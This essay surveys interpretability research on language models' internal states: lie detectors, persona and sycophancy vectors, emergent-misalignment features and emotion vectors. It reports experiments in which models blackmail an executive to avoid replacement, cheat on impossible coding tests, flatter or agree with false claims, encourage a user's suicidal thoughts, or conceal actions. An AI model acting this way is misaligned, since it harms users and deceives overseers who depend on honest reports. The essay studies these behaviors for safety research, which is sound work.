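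The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction from 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. A text classifier could also tell the two sets of questions apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question.

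Researchers can test whether a model knows an answer by asking it in a setting where it has no reason to lie. This avoids some of the circularity, because they don't first have to decide whether any of the model's denials are deceptive. There is no comparable test for intent. A model that denies knowing a dangerous fact may be trying to mislead the user, or it may have learned the denial as a way of refusing.

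How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be useful alongside other methods even if they respond only to something correlated with lying. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95 percent probability".

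For the weak hope, Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labelled lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one has access to the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the time, the detector must be providing useful information. In a game like Werewolf, where some players have secret roles, the detector might only be detecting who is a werewolf, so the advantage should also carry over to games with different roles.

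## Character traits: persona vectors and the division of sycophancy

Unlike a lie, which is a single act, a trait such as sycophancy appears over many conversations. Sycophancy means flattering people and telling them what they want to hear. AI companies train some traits into their models on purpose, as Anthropic did when it trained its Claude 3 models to be more curious, open-minded and thoughtful. Lambert (2026) calls this character training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning text predictors into chatbots. Ordinary benchmarks often miss such changes, so it would be useful to measure traits from a model's activations.

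### From a description to a persona vector

The usual internal measure of a character trait is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Lambert describes the procedure, and each step depends on an assumption about the word for the trait.

The persona vector method begins with a name and a description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". The researcher assumes that these words describe one trait. But this description mentions two kinds of behavior, and no later step checks whether they are part of the same trait.

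A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one telling the model under study to display the trait and the other telling it to avoid the trait. The model under study answers questions under both. This method assumes that a model told to be sycophantic is in much the same internal state as one that flatters users unprompted. Research on lying gives some reason to doubt this, since probes trained on instructed lies have often missed spontaneous ones.

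Next, the researcher averages the activations over each response and computes a difference-in-means vector at each of several layers. Subtracting one mean from the other always yields a vector, even if the responses have nothing in common beyond the instruction that produced them. The researcher then keeps the vector that steers the trait most strongly. Someone has to judge which steered responses are sycophantic, which again relies on the everyday meaning of the word. Because the researcher chooses the persona vector for its steering strength, its success at steering is partly a result of that choice.

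Steering a model more strongly with the finished vector can make the trait more pronounced. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered toward "evil" at a strength of 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice but remains mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

To monitor a trait, a researcher takes the activation h at the last token of the prompt and measures how far it extends along the trait's vector. This predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply before the model writes it. The vector came from responses, so this works only if the same direction also matters while the model is reading the prompt. Developers can also use persona vectors to find training examples likely to shift a model's character. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the training examples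 without moving in that direction itself.

### A trait, a concept or a goal

Templeton and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait than a concept. People can flatter others without having any concept of sycophancy. The published results don't establish whether the feature marks the disposition, the concept (which a model needs to describe a fawning courtier in a novel), or even an explicit goal of being sycophantic.

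A researcher could test whether a feature represents the concept of flattery or a disposition to flatter by having the model write an essay against flattery for a user who has asked for blunt criticism. A feature for the concept should be active, but one for the disposition should not. To test for a goal of ingratiation, the researcher could tell the model that the user despises compliments. A model with that goal would switch to another way of winning the user's favor, while one with only a habit of complimenting people would keep complimenting the user.

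Steering alone may not show whether a vector represents a trait of the model or a concept. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and steered it toward sadism for part of the reply. That part described Marlin, the clownfish who crosses the ocean to find his son, as a manipulator who relishes the suffering of others. Steering made a character in the essay sadistic, but the essay contains no sign that Llama had become cruel to its reader.

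A disposition also persists when nothing is triggering it, so a flatterer is still a flatterer while asleep. In a language model, a lasting trait would be like Chalmers's dispositional beliefs, and activations would show it only when the model was exercising it. A low sycophancy score on a question about train times is therefore no evidence that the model isn't sycophantic. A persona vector is better suited to detecting episodes of sycophancy. To infer the trait, a researcher would need scores from many situations that invite flattery.

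### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two behaviors usually described as sycophancy, agreement and praise, go together. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model got right when asked neutrally. For example, agreeing with a user who says "I believe 18-12 = 5" is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the accompanying answer is right.

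The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each behavior at each layer of Qwen3-30B. Up to about layer 10, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. These layers seemed to represent agreement but not whether it was warranted. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

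Steering seemed to confirm the separation. Pushing Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic-agreement vector changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points.

For the two kinds of agreement, these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Before steering, the model agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the incorrect ones, so genuine agreement could only fall and sycophantic agreement could only rise. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered away from the first and toward the second. A single direction for "agree with the user" would have given the same results. Steering toward it would have increased only agreement with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its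 maximum. Steering away from it would have reduced agreement with true claims, while agreement with false ones stayed near zero.

A harder test avoids much of this problem. It used questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport, asked by a user who suspects a secret military base. The unsteered model went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as it changed any other behavior, and the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much. Together with the different directions in the later layers, this is fairly good evidence that the model treats the two kinds of agreement differently. The evidence on praise comes almost entirely from compliments the researchers added to responses, because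 the realistic benchmarks don't test for flattery.

It is less clear what the sycophantic-agreement vector represents. In the controlled data, a sycophantic answer is also a false answer to a question the model can answer correctly, so the vector could be a truth direction with its sign reversed. If so, steering with it should also have made the model reject correct claims, but it hardly did. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty.

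### What a pooled vector measures

Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" successfully without distinguishing agreement from praise. To see how this is possible, let a be a direction for sycophantic agreement and p a direction for praise, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. Suppose half of a researcher's sycophantic examples contain only agreement and half only praise. The difference-in-means vector is then (a + p)/2, and scaled to length 1 it becomes

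c = (a + p)/√2.

Its cosine with each of the original directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Now take a response with an amount x of agreement and an amount y of praise. Measured from the average of the neutral examples, its activation is xa + yp, and its score on the pooled vector is

c·(xa + yp) = (x + y)/√2.

A response scores 1.41 if it has 2 units of agreement and no praise, 2 units of praise and no agreement, or 1 unit of each. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that endorses a false claim from one that corrects the claim and compliments the user. Steering with c adds 0.71 units of each behavior per unit of strength, so the vector passes a test of use even though it combines agreement and praise.

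The mixture also depends on the examples. If nine in ten contained agreement and one in ten contained praise, the pooled vector would have a cosine of 0.99 with the agreement vector a and 0.11 with the praise vector p. Two researchers using different examples could therefore both publish a "sycophancy vector" but measure mostly different behaviors.

Vennemeyer and colleagues give a more general explanation, based on a 2023 result by Nora Belrose. Even when the labels lump different things together, a difference-in-means vector overlaps with every direction that could linearly encode those labels. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a trait word refers to one thing.

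### Factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) further divides sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim but gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model is neutral about an opinion at first but adopts the user's view after similar pushback. The paper takes its standard of evidence from cognitive science, which treats two processes as distinct if each can fail while the other keeps working.

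The results differed between models. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84. A probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUC of 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinion cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the probe's AUC was 0.91 on new factual cases but 0.61 on opinion cases. Steering Llama with the opinion vector changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the factual vector.

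Separating the two also made it easier to reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could reduce factual sycophancy to 11 percent and opinion sycophancy to 14 percent without spoiling too many answers. With separate vectors, they reached 9 and 7 percent. They acknowledge that the two sets of conversations may still have differed in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Such differences would make the two kinds of sycophancy look more distinct than they are, but would not easily explain why the same method found so much overlap in Gemma.

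If the result holds up, no single list of the kinds of sycophancy will fit every model. One term for giving in to the user may be enough to describe Gemma, while describing Llama seems to take two.

### Persona features after fine-tuning

Researchers who make persona vectors choose the trait word first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead began with a change in behavior, looked for the features responsible and named them last. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. This produced emergent misalignment, which Sturgeon and colleagues later studied with truth probes. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

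The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the about 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. To name the ten, they read the texts that activated each feature most, had the reasoning model o3 interpret them, and listed the words whose output directions were closest to the feature's own.

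The feature with the strongest effect, number 10 in the ranking, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. One of its top examples was a conversation in which German airmen reminisce about wartime raids. Among chat prompts, it responded to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Its closest words included "killing" and "executions". Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues called it a "toxic persona" because it was consistently connected with a kind of character.

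Choosing "persona" over "trait" matters for the explanation because a character has many habits at once. Training on bad car advice may strengthen a character who would give such advice, along with that character's views on bank robbery. Some separate evidence for this comes from versions of the reasoning model o3-mini that were rewarded for bad advice. Their chains of thought sometimes included mentions of taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy persona".

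But the toxic persona did not account for all of the misbehavior. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehavior as any of the fine-tuned models. Some of the ten names are also poor guides to a feature's effects. Wang's group labelled one feature "first person narrative" after the text that activates it, although it too steers the model toward misalignment.

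Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Training on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers generated from the same content did. This fits the distinction between a concept and a disposition. A model can learn what villains are like from stories, but may need practice answering as a villain before it behaves like one.

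### One feature behind two kinds of misbehavior

Wang's method selects features that become more active, and these need not be the ones that cause the behavior. In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated each feature's causal contribution directly. They asked how much less likely a given response would become if the feature's activity in the prompt were set to its average. Running the model again for each of about two million features would cost too much, so they used the approximation

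δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the response changes with the activation, and this loss is high when the response is unlikely. The estimate δ is large when a feature is unusually active and its activity makes the response more likely. For each prompt, the researchers compared δ for a bad response with δ for a good one.

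They did this for a model that was broadly misaligned after training on false health information, and for another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than steering with any other feature they tested.

In everyday language, evil and sycophancy seem far apart, since one resembles malice and the other excessive kindness. The evidence for the feature's name was mixed. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it as long political arguments. The words closest to the feature were dramatic ones such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the steered responses were aggressive and inflammatory. The researchers settled on "provocative", which loosely fits all three. Perhaps the feature makes responses more extreme in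 general, so that a model inclined to agree with the user agrees wildly. A researcher who had looked only for "sycophancy" or only for "evil" could easily have missed the connection between them.

### Human patterns of personality

Researchers can compare a model's internal directions with what psychologists have learned about how human traits go together. The most widely used scheme is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues, whose results Lambert reports, made persona vectors for both ends of each dimension. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions (−0.84), while vectors for different dimensions were close to perpendicular.

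Perpendicular vectors can still have overlapping effects, because later layers may mix them. Blas and colleagues steered 13 models along Big Five vectors and scored their answers to questions such as what they would do if they saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. The steered trait usually changed nearly in proportion to the steering strength, but other traits changed too.

Some of this would be expected in people too. On one common account, conscientious people tend to be agreeable and less neurotic, and extraverted people tend to be open to experience. Blas and colleagues checked four such pairings in each model and found that 46 percent of the cases they could assess fitted the human pattern. A pairing counted as a fit only if all its correlations had the right sign, a demanding standard that no model met for every pairing.

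Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, made a more detailed comparison using questionnaire answers from 272 Taiwanese students, which covered 16 characteristics such as empathic concern, extraversion and loneliness. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would. The larger models reproduced the human correlations between characteristics but exaggerated them.

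Hsu and colleagues then trained probes on nine models to predict a student's answers from the activations just before the model replied. In Llama 8B Instruct, the correlations among the predicted characteristics closely matched the human ones (r = 0.83). But the probes were trained on the students' real answers, and much of the human pattern may have come from that training data. Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.73, although its own answers showed much weaker correlations than the students' answers. Predictions for individual students were only modestly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.29 in Llama.

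A separate test made a vector for each characteristic from contrasting prompts, as in the persona-vector procedure, and compared the angles between the vectors with the human correlations. The match was only 0.37 in the same Llama model, 0.66 in the best model, and close to zero in all seven models without instruction training.

The steering results were weaker still. If these directions work as the traits do in people, pushing a model toward loneliness should affect its answers about related characteristics more than those about unrelated ones. In Llama, the changes correlated with the human pattern at r = 0.28 for directions fitted by regression. For directions from contrasting prompts, r was 0.14, which could easily be chance. Hsu and colleagues describe the steering as exploratory and do not claim that the directions produce the model's answers about the students. The traits being studied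 were also the students', and a model may be good at working out how a lonely person would answer a questionnaire without having any such trait itself.

### Refining trait words or replacing them

Chalmers expects researchers to refine their categories of attitude, a process he calls conceptual engineering. He notes that the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long stressed that terms such as "belief" and "desire" are crude. Trait words could be crude too.

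The work on sycophancy mostly refines existing vocabulary. People already know that flattering someone differs from giving in to them, and the internal evidence shows that the difference matters for measuring and changing a model. A developer learns little from hearing that a model is "less sycophantic" if the model now gives fewer compliments but agrees with just as many false claims.

The "provocative" feature is a better candidate for a replacement because it cuts across the old categories. Another candidate is the Assistant Axis, from work by Lu and colleagues that Lambert describes. They computed vectors for more than 275 characters and found the direction along which these varied most. The model's default assistant and characters such as engineers and analysts were at one end, and bards, tricksters and prophets were at the other. No ordinary trait word means "close to the default assistant",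 but a model's position on this axis was informative. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range for an assistant prevented this.

Neither candidate makes the older words unnecessary. Researchers still had to decide which replies were misaligned, sycophantic or harmful before they could show that the new categories predicted anything. The psychometric results give even less reason to replace human trait terms, because researchers took the terms from questionnaires and then looked for matching directions. For now, the case for refining trait words is stronger than the case for replacing them, and Baez's results suggest that some refinements will hold only for particular models.

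## Emotion: the emotion vectors found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions usually come and go with events, unlike lasting traits such as sycophancy. Language models sometimes sound happy to help, or frustrated when a task goes badly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarizes a study published that April, in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal states behind such language in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

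A text predictor could plausibly develop such states because emotions affect what people write. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model predicts the letter better if it represents what the customer feels. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should react to everything, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

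A system can represent an emotion without having it. A therapist who recognizes a patient's panic is using the concept of panic, and can stay calm while doing so, even if they predict very well what the patient will do next. Most of the dispute about the study is over whether Claude's internal states are more like the therapist's or the patient's.

### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The topics were mostly everyday predicaments, such as a chef getting a harsh review or a traveler missing an important event because of a delayed flight. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reprints these materials and describes the rest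 of the procedure to repeat it on Google's Gemma 2 27B.

The researchers ran the stories back through Sonnet and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is then

v = mean(h in stories about e) − mean(h in all the stories).

Each emotion vector is a difference-in-means vector that uses the other emotions as the contrast. The "afraid" vector therefore captures how frightened characters differ from sad, proud or playful ones. Anything all 171 emotions share cancels out, and so do the topics, because the stories for each emotion cover the same hundred topics.

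The raw vectors could still respond to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions u₁, u₂, … along which these varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ(v·uᵢ)uᵢ.

If v were (3, 4) and neutral text varied mainly along (1, 0), for example, the cleaned vector would be (0, 4).

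Stories about different emotions also tend to describe different situations, and neither subtraction removes those differences. A desperate chef probably has fewer options than a playful one, even if both stories begin with the same bad review. The vector for "desperate" may therefore partly represent having few options.

### Checks on what the vectors track

The first check used a large collection of other documents. According to Anthropic, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Hollowell's vectors for Gemma also picked out suitable passages, but for about half the emotions, the single most active token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. This happened 66 percent of the time with random directions, so the emotion vectors did better than chance. Still, in the 148 cases where one of the top documents contained the emotion word itself,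 activation peaked on that word only 9 times.

The vectors for similar emotions were also hard to tell apart on ordinary text. The "frightened" and "scared" vectors shared 19 of their 20 most active passages, and eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token. These passages show fewer distinctions between emotions than the list of 171 words suggests.

A second check used scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. In one set of prompts, a user reported having taken some Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Since the wording was otherwise the same, these changes must have reflected some assessment of what the number meant rather than a response to emotional vocabulary.

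Hollowell had less success with the original study's 12 implicit scenarios. The intended emotion did not have the highest raw score in any of them. After Hollowell adjusted for each vector's baseline, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 emotions for all 12, but Hollowell chose the adjustment after seeing the raw scores and treats the adjusted result only as a clue. The test also put Gemma at a disadvantage, because Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message, where the original study had found a weaker signal than at the start of the assistant's turn.

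The third check concerned preferences. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71.

That correlation alone could mean only that the vector detects pleasant descriptions, and that Claude has learned to choose pleasant things. Steering is a better test because it leaves the description unchanged. When the researchers steered with "blissful" while Claude read an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing an activity whose score is D points above its rival's is

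1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If Claude had chosen an activity half the time, it would therefore choose it about 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. The vectors affect what Claude says it would rather do, but steering may change how Claude understands the activity rather than how it evaluates it.

### The same geometry in other models

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from sluggish to excited. Claude's emotion vectors varied most along two directions that roughly matched these dimensions. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a 1977 study of human ratings, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

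Hollowell obtained correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma, a base model with no assistant training, so the arrangement does not depend on a developer training a model to seem warm or concerned. However, the arousal result appeared only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. The median correlation fell to 0.43 with random subsets of 27 emotions, and Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

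van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that arousal also depended on who had written the stories. They tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories by each. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, both models reached more than 0.4 on Gemma's stories, but neither got above 0.21 on those by Apertus. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contained more physical signs of excitement, though they did not check.

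None of this is strong evidence that a model has anything like emotions. A model could learn that "joyful" is closer to "cheerful" than to "gloomy" just from how people use the words. Some of the geometry was already present in Gemma's input embeddings, where valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48. Arousal correlated at only 0.18 in the embeddings and depended much more on later processing.

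These replications also give little evidence about whether the models use the emotion vectors, because neither steered the models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did intervene on two small Qwen models, using eight emotions. Probes given only the eight emotion scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90 percent of the time. Removing the emotion directions lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a similar effect on the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and could have been chance. The models seemed to rely on those directions for only a small part of the sentiment information in their activations.

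### Blackmail and impossible tests

The best-known experiment put Claude in the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first activated while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It activated again as Alex reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, and it subsided when Alex went back to routine emails.

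Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report a high of 72 percent and a low of zero. They attribute the higher rate to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, whereas Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately. The experiment used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely behaves this way.

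Other emotions had more surprising effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but stronger steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. These results are hard to explain if the vectors only make the text more negative, because adding anger and reducing nervousness both increased blackmail even though both emotions are unpleasant.

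In a second experiment, Claude had to write code for tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and peaked as Claude considered a shortcut that worked only because the test lists happened to share a mathematical property. The activity fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased such cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

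The text Claude wrote while cheating could be misleading. Suppressing "calm" made Claude cheat more often, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but Claude's reasoning sometimes seemed composed and methodical. In those cases, a reader looking for signs of desperation in the transcript would have missed the steering's effect. This is one of the better arguments for measuring activations as well as reading the output, if "desperate" is the right name for the vector.

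### Functional emotions without a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions". They mean that the model expresses itself and behaves in ways modeled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this. A model that only imitated angry text word by word would meet the behavioral part of this definition but not the internal part. The definition does not require the model to feel anything, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

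The vectors also lack the persistence people expect of emotions. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke, but Claude's vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. In the blackmail test, the executive's desperation and Alex's activated the same vector within one transcript.

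The researchers also looked for a more lasting state. Hollowell recounts that they trained a separate logistic probe to read a character's underlying emotion even when the character was not expressing it. On ordinary documents, the probe's scores were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably overfitted to its training examples.

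Despite this failure, the model may still keep a record of how a character feels. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could work out Alex's state again at each step without holding one activation constant. This would produce a series of similar episodes rather than a mood. Whether the difference matters depends on what a mood does. If the model consistently recovered the same emotion after an unrelated interruption, and that emotion affected its next decision, the lack of constant activity would seem fairly unimportant. If the emotion returned only when the text mentioned it, the vector would look more like a reader's understanding of the scene.

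Assistant training appears to adjust these representations more than it creates them. The researchers applied the same vectors to Claude before and after that training and found similar patterns of activity, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. This could equally be a change in Claude's temperament or in the kind of character the model has learned to write.

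### Goldenberg and Gross's reply

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross accept that an emotion doesn't require a face, a body or conscious feeling. They ask whether Claude's states do what emotions do. On their account, an emotion involves interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns and changing how the person deals with it. In fear, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the person becomes readier to flee, and they consider these changes part of the fear rather than consequences of it.

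Goldenberg and Gross give Claude partial credit for interpretation, since its vectors respond to what a situation means. But they see the vectors' consistency as a problem. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a large review of brain imaging found no distinct brain regions reliably associated with particular emotions. The two researchers think a uniform "afraid" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like fear.

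This argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging the activations from 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ. The method therefore could not have revealed the variability in question. An emotion vector is also quite unlike a brain region, since it is a pattern spread across thousands of numbers. To compare Claude with people on this point, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary from one frightened character to the next. The averaging also limits what Sofroniew and colleagues can infer, because one vector per word does not show that the model has one state per emotion.

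The objection about reorganization is more serious. According to Goldenberg and Gross, Claude performs the same fixed computation at every step, and its emotion vectors affect the output only in the way any other feature of the context would. Telling Alex that the deadline was now earlier might also make blackmail more likely, but that wouldn't make the deadline an emotion.

Although a transformer's computation has a fixed structure, its activations help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Steering with "desperate" could make Alex draw more on the emails about the deadline and less on everything else, which would resemble a narrowing of attention. Researchers can't tell from blackmail rates whether this happens, but they could find out by comparing how much weight the model gives to each email with and without steering.

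Speed can be tested too. A model takes the same number of steps to produce each token, but it can deliberate at length before acting or hardly at all. Some evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation of that model, that steering with emotion vectors changed how much it deliberated before destructive actions. Negative emotion vectors made it more likely to stop and think, and positive ones made it more likely to go ahead. Steering therefore changed how the model reached a decision as well as what it decided.

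The third item on Goldenberg and Gross's list of what would persuade them is a change in the type and likelihood of responses. The rise in the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent is such a change, and the same vector also promoted cheating in an unrelated programming task. A concept used only to understand other people would probably not have these effects, just as a therapist can understand a patient's panic without panicking.

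The model might, though, be behaving like an actor playing someone who panics. Alex is a character in a situation that resembles a thriller, and a model with a strong representation of desperation may simply write what a desperate character would do next. This possibility makes little difference for safety, because a model playing a part still sends the blackmail email, but it matters a good deal for whether the model has an emotion. The duration of the steering also matters for that question, because Goldenberg and Gross want evidence of a sustained change that the system produces itself, and in these experiments the researchers kept the vector active for as long as they chose.

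So the vectors influence the assistant's behavior more than the phrase "representations of emotion concepts" suggests, but the experiments do not show the coordinated changes in attention, speed and motivation that would make them emotions on Goldenberg and Gross's account. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more sympathetic to the word "emotion". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Rust points out that people speak of a laptop's memory without supposing it remembers anything as they do, and that "emotion" could have a similar functional sense, but still thinks another word would cause less confusion, if anyone could find a good one.

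### Emotions or situations

Peiris instead questions whether emotion is the right category. The vectors might track features of situations, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would also pick up the lack of options.

Steering alone cannot tell these possibilities apart, just as it could not show that "sycophancy" was a single thing. If the "desperate" vector overlaps with a direction for "no options left", steering with it would increase blackmail even if only the "no options left" direction affected the model's choices.

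Some features in other models do look like this. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes features in a Llama model that each responded most strongly to a particular emotion. The one for boredom promoted words such as "wait" and "patience", and the one for excitement promoted "festival" and "concert".

The Mythos findings give Peiris's view some support. Steering toward paranoia (an emotion) and steering toward perfectionism (a personality trait) both made destructive actions less common. A shared element of caution would explain this more simply than two separate accounts. The link between preferences and pleasant emotions was also less clear in Mythos. Task preference correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across models), while its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22.

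Other parts of Peiris's case are less convincing. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but people can be desperate and composed at once. Peiris also finds it odd that, after Mythos struggled with an impossible proof, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" activity rose while it presented a wrong one. But a student who mistakenly thinks they have solved a problem also feels satisfied, because emotions depend on how things seem. So it matters whether Mythos thought the proof was right, and a truth probe might help to determine that.

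Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned concealment and avoiding suspicion, but had not reported the activity of the emotion vectors. If that activity did not change while the concealment features were active, monitoring for desperation would miss an important kind of misbehavior. This would show that the emotion vectors leave something out, but not that they are misnamed. To test whether the "desperate" vector is named correctly, researchers could write stories about characters who are calm although they have no options, or desperate although they have many, and see whether the vector tracks the character's emotion or situation.

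Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found further evidence without starting from emotional stories. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, they trained models in a maze whose contents had no emotional meaning, and made one vector from rewarded paths and another from punished ones. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotion concepts and promoted words for failure and impossibility. Steering with it also led the models to give negative reports about themselves. The researchers interpret the vector as part of an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals.

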